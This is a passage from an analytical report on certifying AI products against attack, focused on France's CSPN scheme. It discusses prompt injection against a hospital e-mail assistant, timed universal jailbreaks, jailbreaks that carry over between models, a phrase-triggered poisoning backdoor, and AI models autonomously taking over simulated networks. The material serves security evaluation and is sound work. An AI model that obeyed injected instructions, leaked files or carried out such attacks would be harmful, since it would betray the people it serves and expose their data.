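CSPN evaluators start by looking for known vulnerabilities, so ANSSI refuses products that contain components whose vulnerabilities nobody tracks. Such a component might be a beta version, an abandoned program, or open-source software with too few users for anyone to follow its flaws. ANSSI explains that without tracking, evaluators cannot use public vulnerability records to judge whether a component has known flaws, and a CSPN evaluation no longer serves its purpose.

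Public records of this kind usually tie a flaw to particular versions of a particular product. They include some flaws in AI products, especially in the code around a model. But no comparable record exists of the messages that a given version of a language model mishandles, and even the model's supplier would not have a complete one. Evaluators can instead get lists of *types* of attack, which several organisations have compiled.

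ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI*, a July 2024 technical report from a European standards body, comes closest to a laboratory manual. It covers how to design tests, how to judge their results and when to stop. Its table of contents has 19 entries for adversarial attacks, 12 for attacks that require full knowledge of the model and 7 for attacks that require none. Its newest dated reference is from June 2021, about three years before publication and well before ChatGPT's release. Many of the attacks were developed on image classifiers, and none of the headings concerns prompt injection or jailbreaks.

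Attacks have changed since ETSI wrote its definitions. ETSI's report defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input", such as noise added to an image, but a prompt injection works because of its meaning. The report also covers only the learned component and leaves testing of the finished system to others, although a prompt injection does most of its damage through whatever the model is connected to.

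ETSI's chapters on judging results have aged better. They describe what testers call the oracle problem. A tester needs to know the right output to give a verdict, but nobody knows all the right outputs of a learned component in advance. Metamorphic testing partly addresses this by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. An evaluator could give the assistant an ordinary message, then the same message with a stranger's instruction added, and check whether the assistant tries to do anything extra. The evaluator doesn't have to decide what the perfect summary would be. The method fails if the assistant makes the same mistake both times, and the evaluator has to repeat each comparison because replies vary from run to run.

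ETSI's guidance is less helpful on when to stop testing. Testers of conventional software often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that their tests have executed. ETSI describes similar measures for neural networks, based on how many of the network's internal values the tests have activated, and how strongly. But it also cites a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. A laboratory could therefore activate nearly every part of a network and still not know how well it resists attack.

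The US standards institute NIST maintains a broader taxonomy of attacks, and the March 2025 edition covers both predictive and generative models. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and treats prompt injection as a separate category. Evaluators can use it as a shared vocabulary and to check that they have not overlooked an entire class of attack. NIST does not prescribe how many attacks a laboratory should attempt in each category or how many may succeed before the system fails the evaluation.

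The French catalogue, which Campus Cyber and Hub France IA published in February 2026, is more recent and more practical. It draws on NIST's work, MITRE ATLAS (a public knowledge base of attacks on AI), lists by the software security group OWASP, and ANSSI's recommendations. It arranges attacks by stage of a system's life, from data collection to the product's retirement, and describes the main ones on separate sheets with measures for prevention and repair. It rates how easy an attack is by time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. Attack-potential scoring uses nearly the same factors, so a CSPN evaluator would find the rating familiar.

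Its compilers say that it does not cover every system and that further versions will follow. The previous edition came out in May 2025, nine months earlier. The new one expands the taxonomy, includes more attack sheets, and discusses systems that act on a user's behalf. At that pace, four more editions would appear during the three years a CSPN certificate is valid.

CEN-CENELEC's committee on AI has also been drafting a European standard, prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems, to support the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. A standard like this could give laboratories a common set of threats to consider. It is less clear whether it would also give them pass marks, since there is little agreement on what the pass mark should be for most learned functions.

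A list of known attack types gives a laboratory a starting point. If prompt injection is on the list, an evaluator who ignored it would be negligent. But "prompt injection" covers any text that makes a model obey the wrong person, and an evaluator who has tried two hundred such texts cannot tell from the list what share of possible injections they represent.

### How laboratories certify biometric recognition

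Some learned components can have a proper pass-or-fail test, and biometric recognition is the strongest example. Modern face recognition depends on neural networks. Laboratories test biometric systems, including their resistance to deliberate deception, and organisations issue certificates based on the results.

For CSPN, ANSSI accepts authentication by passwords and standard cryptography, but excludes biometric authentication and enrolment systems, such as those that check a new customer's identity. The counterexample therefore comes from outside fixed-effort certification, and from a field where agreeing on how to test took years.

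Two international standards provide most of the method. ISO/IEC 19989, published in 2020, extends the Common Criteria to biometric systems. Its three parts cover the general framework, recognition performance, and the detection of presentation attacks. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, to pass as another person. ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose second edition appeared in 2023, explains how to test for these attacks and report the results.

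Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, a laboratory groups fakes into "species". Fakes belong to the same species if people make them by the same method from the same kinds of material. If the laboratory presents fakes of species $s$ to the system $n_s$ times and the system accepts $a_s$ of them, the acceptance rate for that species is

$$r_s=\frac{a_s}{n_s}$$

The laboratory reports each species of fake separately, because an average could hide one that works well. Suppose a system accepts none of 150 printed photographs and 60 of 150 masks. The average is 20%, but an attacker would use a mask and succeed 40% of the time. Whoever runs the certification decides whether 40% is too high, because the standard sets no limit.

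The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes alternatives to passwords, does set limits. Its biometric programme sorts fakes into three levels by the effort of making them:

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | less than a day | none in particular | ordinary |
| B | less than a week | some proficiency | ordinary or specialised |
| C | more than a week | expert | specialised or custom-made |

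FIDO's first requirements, from 2018, had laboratories test attacks at levels A and B. A system could accept at most 20% of the fakes of any tested type. In normal use, it could wrongly match two different people in at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons and wrongly reject the right person at most 3% of the time. FIDO has since revised its requirements, so these limits illustrate the method but may not be current.

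The permitted error rate determined the number of test subjects. For faces, FIDO required at least 245 people. Comparing each person with every other gives $245\times 244/2=29{,}890$ pairs, just about enough for an error-free test to support a claimed error rate of one in 10,000. Supporting a stricter claim would require more people.

A phone that accepted one cheap fake in ten could have passed FIDO's 2018 test, whereas CSPN has no such allowance for cheap attacks that work. Allowing a success rate lets evaluators certify a component that everyone expects to make mistakes, but the certificate is reassuring only if the attacker gets few tries. If each try has a 20% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker with five tries gets in about 67% of the time. Partly for this reason, phones use ordinary code to lock after a few failures.

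Several features of biometrics make such a test possible, and language models share only some of them. One is that recognition has a known right answer. The laboratory knows who is standing in front of the camera, so it can tell whether the system was right. Some of the e-mail assistant's functions can be checked in the same way, such as keeping a planted file inside the mailbox. For others, such as summarising, the right answer is often a matter of judgement, and almost all of a general chatbot's functions are of this kind.

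The input also arrives through a narrow channel. A presentation attack has to be a physical object in front of a sensor, and the number of ways to make a convincing face is limited. The existing tests did not cover a second channel that people later found, in which an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video directly into the software. European standards bodies published a separate technical specification for such attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. An e-mail assistant's channel is wide from the start, since anything a person can write might arrive in the mailbox.

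Fakes within a species tend to behave alike. Two masks from the same mould and material will probably do about equally well, so the laboratory can learn something about the next mask from 150 presentations. Researchers can also group prompt injections by language, length or pretext. But two messages with the same pretext may get very different results from the same model, and nobody has shown that any grouping predicts the success of the next message as well as a mask's material does.

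Making another fake also takes money and effort. A level B fake may take days to produce, and an attacker has to make a new one to impersonate a second person. A prompt injection may take just as long to develop, but once someone has published it, anyone can copy it in seconds and send it to every hospital that uses the assistant. A class defined by the first attacker's effort would soon overstate the effort everyone else needs.

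A biometric-style test is still possible for a language model's narrower jobs. For the planted file, a laboratory could define several classes of message, fix the number of attempts in each, and report the attack success rate for the worst class. Somebody would then have to choose the highest permitted rate. FIDO could accept a fairly high one because the attacker usually needs the phone in hand and has only a few tries. The assistant's attacker can send a thousand messages from another country, so even a 1% success rate would probably be too high for the hospital.

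## Whether evaluators' person-days measure what an attack would cost

A CSPN laboratory works for 25 person-days, but its verdict depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to do the same damage. The evaluator has to estimate that difficulty, and ANSSI's points table converts the estimate into a pass or a fail. The estimate is uncertain for any product, and for a learned component the table also leaves out several things that make attacks easier.

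### The points table

The default table in ANSSI's criteria has five factors. The evaluator picks one level for each and adds up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the attack and carry it out | up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Attacker's expertise | layperson: 0; competent: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
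| Knowledge of the product | none or public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | unnecessary or unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: no points value |
| Equipment | none or standard: 0; specialised software: 2 |

An access rating of "None" has no points value because it means protective measures around the product make the attack impossible. Attacks that need physical tampering have their own tables.

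An attack with a total score of 0 to 9 is within reach of a "basic" attacker, and one with a score of 10 to 13 is within reach of an "enhanced-basic" attacker. An attack in either range defeats the product. An attack that scores 14 or more requires at least a "moderate" attacker and does not defeat the product.

The malicious e-mail that took a competent attacker four days scored 4, and it would have scored the same if it had taken a full week. If the vendor trains the assistant against such messages until only an expert working for two months can get a patient's file out, time scores 7 and expertise scores 6. The other factors score 0 because the attacker uses public documentation and standard software, and anyone can write to the hospital. The total is 13, so the assistant still fails.

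Two months of full-time work is a little over 40 working days. A standard evaluation without cryptography takes 25 person-days, and attacking the product is only one of its five phases. ANSSI's threshold therefore covers attacks that the laboratory could not carry out from start to finish in the time it has. When only time and expertise score points, these are the longest attacks that still fail a product:

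| Attacker | Longest attack that fails the product | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 4 months | 13 |
| Competent | 3 months | 13 |
| Expert | 2 months | 13 |
| Several experts | 1 month | 12 |

Four months is more than 80 working days, which exceeds even the 60 person-days that ANSSI allows for the largest evaluations.

### The evaluators' head start

Certifiers can reply that evaluators start with more information and access than attackers do. The laboratory has the documentation, can question the developers with their consent, and may receive the source code or an opened-up copy of the product. An evaluator who finds a flaw in the code on the second day can estimate how long an outsider would have needed to find it. Some functions hardly need attacking. Evaluators check the cryptographic design on paper, and anyone can calculate how long it would take to guess a key of a given length.

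An evaluator might also extrapolate from an attack that got halfway. ANSSI's criteria don't explicitly provide for this. They define penetration tests as a way to check whether a vulnerability can be exploited in practice, and they count an attack as complete only if it compromises a listed asset. But they also require an expert opinion on the product's overall resistance, and a promising unfinished attack could reasonably affect that opinion.

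This reply is fairly convincing for a firewall. For the language model in an e-mail assistant, source code is much less useful, but other inside information could still save weeks. The vendor could hand over its record of past failures and the instructions it gives the model. It could also provide a copy with the filters switched off, so that the evaluator can tell which layer stopped an attack. With the model's parameters, the laboratory could also run automated searches that most outsiders can't.

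Evaluators have no counterpart to the key-length calculation for language models. Nobody can work out from a model's design how many days of effort it should withstand. An evaluator who has failed for three days also has little basis for saying whether success would take another day or another year. The available measurements of successful attacks vary a great deal.

### How long experts needed

The UK's AISI times its experts when they attack the safeguards of advanced models. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, and AISI counts one as successful only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the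 most heavily defended areas. Jailbreaking the earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time, because an attack that was already public worked on it. Jailbreaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

AISI doesn't name the two systems, so nobody can use these figures to rank products. The figures also come from the well-defended end of the range. Davies, an AISI researcher, quantified the variation in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. According to the summary of the talk (Davies, 2025), jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

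Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a standard test of ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2=0.097$). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort and money the developer put into defences. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's capability to estimate how much effort an attack would take.

ANSSI doesn't evaluate refusals, but its table can still be used to score these attacks. The seven-hour attack took about a working day, so it scores 0 or 1 for time, plus 6 for requiring an expert. With public information, open access and ordinary equipment, which add no points, its total is 6 or 7, well inside the "basic" band. The 10-minute attack scores 6 at most, and probably less, because copying a published attack doesn't take an expert. A fortyfold increase in expert effort, which AISI rightly presents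 as significant progress, adds at most one point to the time score.

An expert's attack counts as a defeat unless it takes more than two months, or upwards of 340 working hours, which is about 50 times as long as the stronger system lasted. The CSPN table was built for products that withstand attack for weeks, and it can barely be used to distinguish a good safeguard from a poor one when both fail within a day.

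The measured hours may also understate the effort these attacks require. AISI's experts had practised on many earlier systems, and the hours don't include that practice. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours. A novice who obtained the finished attack, however, would need hardly any time to use it.

### Finding an attack and reusing it

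ANSSI's table uses one time factor for both finding an attack and carrying it out. Suppose an expert takes three months to develop a message that makes the e-mail assistant leak files. The score is 16, and the assistant passes. If somebody then posts the message online, a layperson can copy it in a minute, using public information and an ordinary mail account, and the score drops to 0.

Conventional exploits also become easy to use once they are public, but usually only until users install a corrected version. The developer of a learned component can't be sure what a repair covers, so the attack's low score may remain valid for some time after the vendor announces a fix.

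Smartcard evaluators already score identifying an attack and exploiting it separately. ANSSI requires them to assign points for each stage using a table from the *Joint Interpretation Library*, a set of shared European guidance. They then add the two scores. The sum might still overstate how well an e-mail assistant resists attack. If identification scored 16 and exploitation 0, the sum would be 16, although anyone with a copy of the attack message could use it.

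Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The scale has four parts:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack
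- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

A technique that is already public gets full marks for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work or is known only to a trusted reporter gets none. The sum of the scores sets a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is 0. A high score here means the attack is dangerous, whereas on ANSSI's table it means the attack is difficult. Anthropic is also rating attacks on its own products, and the scale is an early draft that it has invited others to criticize. Still, the scale would reflect a secret technique becoming public, whereas a CSPN score is fixed on the day of the evaluation.

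Attackers can also reuse jailbreaks on other models. Hall (2026), writing for the AI security company 0DIN in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports the company's counts of jailbreaks that worked on three successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic was clearly closing off old attacks. But the 11 existed before Fable 5 did, so an attacker could have tried them on its first day with almost no effort. The last count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 while 0DIN was still testing.

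Transfer between models can also distort the score for inside knowledge. An attack on the e-mail assistant may seem to require the parameters of its language model, which the supplier keeps secret. If the evaluator rates the parameters as critical information, the score rises by 11 points. An attack that takes a competent attacker a day then scores 14 in total, so it doesn't count. But if the attacker can develop the attack message on a freely available model and it also works on the assistant, the 11 points no longer apply and the score falls to 3. An evaluator who hasn't tried the freely available models won't know which score is right.

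### Computing power and repeated attempts

An attacker can automate much of the work of attacking a language model. OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, in addition to work by human experts. It counts in hours of an Nvidia A100, a GPU, which is the kind of chip that runs most AI models. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million, but it would take few person-days once somebody had written the program.

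Elapsed time is no better as a measure of such a search. On 1,000 chips, 700,000 hours of computing take 29 days, which scores 4 points on ANSSI's table. On 10,000 chips they take about three days, which scores 1. The cost, expertise and software are roughly the same in both cases. In practice, a search that builds on its own results doesn't divide so neatly between machines, but the attack would still rate as easier on the table because the attacker rented more chips for less time. The table's equipment factor has no level for computing power.

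OpenAI's figure describes a defender's search, so it doesn't show what a successful attack would cost. Most criminals wouldn't spend $1 million to read a hospital's mail, but a hostile government might, and so might a group that expected the same attack to work on thousands of customers.

Attackers can also make up for a lack of skill by trying often. A layperson can take a few published attacks, have a program reword them, and send hundreds of versions. Because a language model's replies vary, even a message that failed may work on a later attempt. ANSSI's table has no factor for the number of attempts. The access factor comes closest, since a vendor that blocks suspicious senders limits access. Blocking is a modest obstacle to attacks on an e-mail assistant, as new addresses are free. A service that checks customers' identities before letting them use a model could make repeated attempts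 much harder.

### AI models as attackers

The expertise factor is based on the assumption that skill is scarce, but it is less scarce when a model can supply it. In a test published in April 2026, AISI gave AI models a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and directed them to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

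AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

These were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI says it can't tell from this whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, stresses the same limitations, but gives the human time as 14 hours instead of 20. Both figures are estimates, so a rating that depends on human hours is uncertain too.

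The simulations also involve ordinary networks, not language models. They are relevant to the e-mail assistant's login, servers and other conventional software, and equally to the firewalls and other network products that CSPN laboratories already certify.

A 20-hour attack by an expert scores 7 on ANSSI's table, which is already low enough to fail the product, so automating the attack wouldn't change the verdict. Automation could change the verdict for attacks that score above the threshold. For example, a flaw that an expert needs three months to exploit scores 16, which is acceptable. If a model cut the work to one month and a merely competent person could supervise it, the score would fall to 7, and the product would fail even though it hadn't changed since the laboratory evaluated it.

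No published test shows a reduction of exactly that kind, but there is evidence that both time and expertise are becoming less of a barrier. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Irregular, a security company that tests advanced models, judged that the model significantly helps novices and moderately skilled operators find and exploit vulnerabilities. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the average cost per success was 2.7 times lower than with GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 researched widely used software for several days at a time and found credible flaws, although people supervised and redirected the work. It didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort.

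AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Over the three years that a CSPN certificate lasts, the length would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every 8 months and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI warns against treating its curve as a forecast. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and most of its human times are experts' estimates. The newest models did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could not measure their limit with any precision. Even at the slower rate, an effort rating made when a certificate was issued would be a poor guide by the time it expired.

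### What a laboratory's 25 days would buy

Evaluators can use the same automated tools as attackers, since ANSSI's criteria do not require them to work manually. A laboratory could run automated attacks overnight and use its person-days to choose targets and check results. Twenty-five days would then allow far more testing than in 2011, when ANSSI settled on that figure. If the tools helped attackers and evaluators equally, the budget might remain about as adequate as it is now.

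Evaluators and attackers may not gain equally from AI models. Evaluators need permission to use the most capable models for this work. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block penetration testing, red-teaming and exploit development until the company has better ways to limit these uses to people it trusts. OpenAI runs a programme through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer safeguards. A criminal with a working jailbreak could get help that a laboratory without such an arrangement would be refused. Confidentiality could be another obstacle, because a vendor that lends a laboratory its source code may not want the code sent to an AI developer's servers.

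Attackers can also spend more when a search looks promising. In AISI's simulations, models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and AISI expects they would have gone further with a higher limit. A laboratory agrees on its price in advance, and if that price covers little computing, its automated search may stop long before a determined attacker's would.

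Certificates would also be harder to compare. Two laboratories could each report 25 person-days even if one used a few free tools and the other used the latest model and a large computing budget. A hospital reading the two reports would see equal effort. AISI reports the model, the number of attempts and the token limit for each attempt, which would be more informative. A CSPN report could include the same details without changing the limit on person-days.

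### A scoring table for AI products

ANSSI could adopt a special table for AI products, as it has for smartcards. For a product like the e-mail assistant, a useful table would have to score at least the following:

- the cost of finding a working attack, in human time and in computing
- the cost of repeating it once someone else has found it, including on other customers' systems
- whether attacks from public collections or from similar models already work
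- the number of attempts needed, and how likely the vendor is to notice them
- the skill an attacker still needs with the AI tools available on the date of the evaluation

The date matters because all the other entries depend on it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Time would usually have the opposite effect on an attack on the e-mail assistant, because better tools would make the attack easier to develop.

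The table would also need a new pass mark. If ANSSI kept the effort of finding an attack as the main criterion, a product could pass with a weakness that anyone could exploit once the attack leaked. If it counted only the effort of repeating an attack, almost any successful prompt injection would fail the product, since repeating one usually takes almost no effort. That rule would be defensible for an assistant that can send patients' files to strangers. Vendors could meet it more easily by restricting what the model can send than by training it to resist every malicious message.

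## What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose the laboratory uses all 25 days without finding a message that makes the e-mail assistant forward a patient's file. The hospital wants to know how likely the next hostile message is to succeed. Statisticians have a simple answer when test inputs are chosen at random, but a CSPN evaluator chooses inputs to break the product.

### The bound from clean trials

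Suppose every trial fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no failures. A rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 failures in a million uses, and the laboratory would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or zero.

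Because a language model's replies vary, a trial consists of one message and one reply. A laboratory that tries 3,000 messages once each learns about a typical message, but if it tries one message 3,000 times, it learns only about that message. Trying each message once can miss harmful replies that are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies to each request, the share with at least one harmful reply was 74.0% for the Llama model and 63.9% for the Qwen model. Another model judged which replies were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, some of these failures would be judging errors. Even so,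 the two models had the same measured rate after one reply and differed by about 10 percentage points after 10,000.

### Why the bound leaves out attackers

Let $D$ be the source from which the laboratory draws its messages, and let $F$ be the set of all messages that make the assistant fail. The bound from a clean test applies to $P_{x\sim D}(x\in F)$, the probability that a message drawn from $D$ belongs to $F$. An attacker, who doesn't draw from $D$, needs only one message in $F$ and a way to find it.

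Data poisoning is the extreme case. If an attacker has trained the model to leak files whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase, a million ordinary messages will probably not trigger the leak, but the attacker will trigger it on the first attempt.

The laboratory could draw its trials from a program that writes prompt injections. After 3,000 trials without a successful attack, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of that program's messages would work. This claim is more useful than one about ordinary mail, but it doesn't cover an attacker who uses another program or edits the messages by hand. Small edits may be enough. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Randomised smoothing turns random samples into a claim about every possible attack, but only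 within a range of inputs that somebody can define.

### Anderson's calculation

A defender can test for far longer than an attacker and still miss the flaw the attacker finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined a large product with 1 million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

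After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson writes that Brian has found 100,000, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. But Anderson's own inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so Brian is worse off than Anderson claimed. On those inputs, after ten years Brian still has slightly under a 10% chance of having found Paddy's first bug, and Paddy has found about ten.

If there are $N$ bugs and each turns up at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, an attacker who tests for $t_A$ hours expects to find $N\lambda t_A$ of them. A defender who tests for $t_D$ hours finds any particular bug with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t_D}$. A larger $N$ helps the attacker, who can use any bug, but it doesn't raise the defender's chance of finding the same one.

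Anderson considers three ways to escape this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy would then need only 100 volunteers. Second, one fix may remove many bugs, such as a new compiler that eliminates a whole class of them. Third, the developer can make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs, though Anderson thought this commercially unlikely for a product like Windows.

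How much of this applies to an e-mail assistant depends on four assumptions:

- *There are a great many flaws, each of them rare.* This probably holds for the language model, since its failures lie scattered among an enormous number of inputs.
- *Different testers find different flaws.* This holds only in part. Attacks carry over between models and people publish them, so evaluators and attackers often start from the same collection. A laboratory that tries everything in the collection will stop a lazy attacker, though not one who starts where the collection ends.
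- *All flaws are equally hard to find.* Anderson assumed this to keep the sums simple. CSPN depends on its being false, because trying easy attacks first makes sense only if some flaws are much easier to find than others.
- *Brian removes what he finds.* Retraining a learned component might remove a whole family of failures, as the compiler does, or only the one message.

Containment is Anderson's third way out, since it reduces the security-critical part to a short piece of ordinary code.

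### Estimating what testers have missed

Software testers often have to decide when to stop a search that has found nothing. Much of their research concerns fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme pointed out that ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and that testers could borrow their methods. Each input corresponds to a catch, and the parts of the software it triggers correspond to species.

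The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimator. Let $f_1$ be the number of species that turned up exactly once in $n$ catches, and assume for now that each catch contains one species. The estimated probability that the next catch contains a new species is

$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose that any one of the $n$ catches came last. It would have added a new species only if no other catch belongs to that species, which is true of exactly $f_1$ catches. If a tester runs 10,000 inputs and 20 species have turned up once, the next input has about a 0.2% chance of revealing a new species. A first failure would also be a new species, so it can't be more likely than a discovery of any kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that testers can also extrapolate from this figure to estimate the risk that would remain after further tests.

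A real input runs many parts of a program at once, which makes the simple Good-Turing formula unreliable. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give a made-up example in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a long, rarely used branch. The number of parts seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their method instead counts the inputs that run at least one part seen only once. The example has 3 such inputs among 100, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

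All of this assumes the search stays the same throughout. Most modern fuzzers adapt by keeping any input that reaches new code and generating variations on it, so the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the campaign goes on. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when the search adapts. They call this adaptive bias. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

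Researchers haven't solved this problem. In 24-hour adaptive campaigns on the same eight programs, Lee and Böhme found that one existing estimator was too low by an average of 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,600. Their own estimator was too high, which is the safer error, by a factor of about 33. Another idea is to wait until the number of program parts reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice, on the theory that adaptation has little effect by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test this idea, published before the experiments were run.

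A CSPN evaluator adapts too, and so do attackers. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant draft a forbidden reply on day 24, the record still shows no successful attack, but an attack is much more likely to succeed on day 26 than it was on day 2. The hospital could not learn this from a clean record alone.

Testers also have to decide what to count as a species in a language model. The first message runs nearly all of the model's code, so testing would look complete after one try if measured by code coverage. Testers could instead sort the replies into kinds of behaviour and count the kinds seen only once. But a serious failure may not look like a new kind of behaviour, since a summary that omits an allergy looks much like one that omits the weather.

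### The rising price of new flaws

Longer searches find more bugs, but the effort needed for each new one rises rapidly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs that used more than four years of computing time in total. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. To find more bugs in the same time, however, the number of machines had to grow exponentially with the number of additional bugs, possibly doubling for each one.

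They illustrate this with a company whose fuzzers, on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding anything. It runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. (The extra machines in their data are hypothetical. Böhme and Falk took real campaigns and shortened the time scale, as if the machines could share work at no cost.)

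This looks much better for the defender than Anderson's calculation. Anderson assumes that all bugs are equally rare, so the attacker's first bug takes about the same effort to find however long the defender has searched. For Böhme and Falk, some bugs are more common than others and turn up first, so a thorough search leaves only bugs that are hard to find. That is good news for a laboratory with a deadline, since another 25 days of the same work might add only one or two findings.

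But the reassurance depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer. A different method may need little effort to find some flaws that the fuzzer would almost never reach. The laboratory would probably learn more by spending its last five days on a second method than by continuing with the first.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The 3/n bound treats every clean trial alike, but some are closer to failure than others. If one message has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the file out and another has one in fifty, both will probably fail on a single try, and the second is far more alarming. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly by researchers at Anthropic, use such near misses to predict failures that a test was too small to show. The method has four steps:

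1. For each test query, measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted output, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
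4. Extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ will exceed is $Q(n)=-(\log n+b)/a$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure before observing one.

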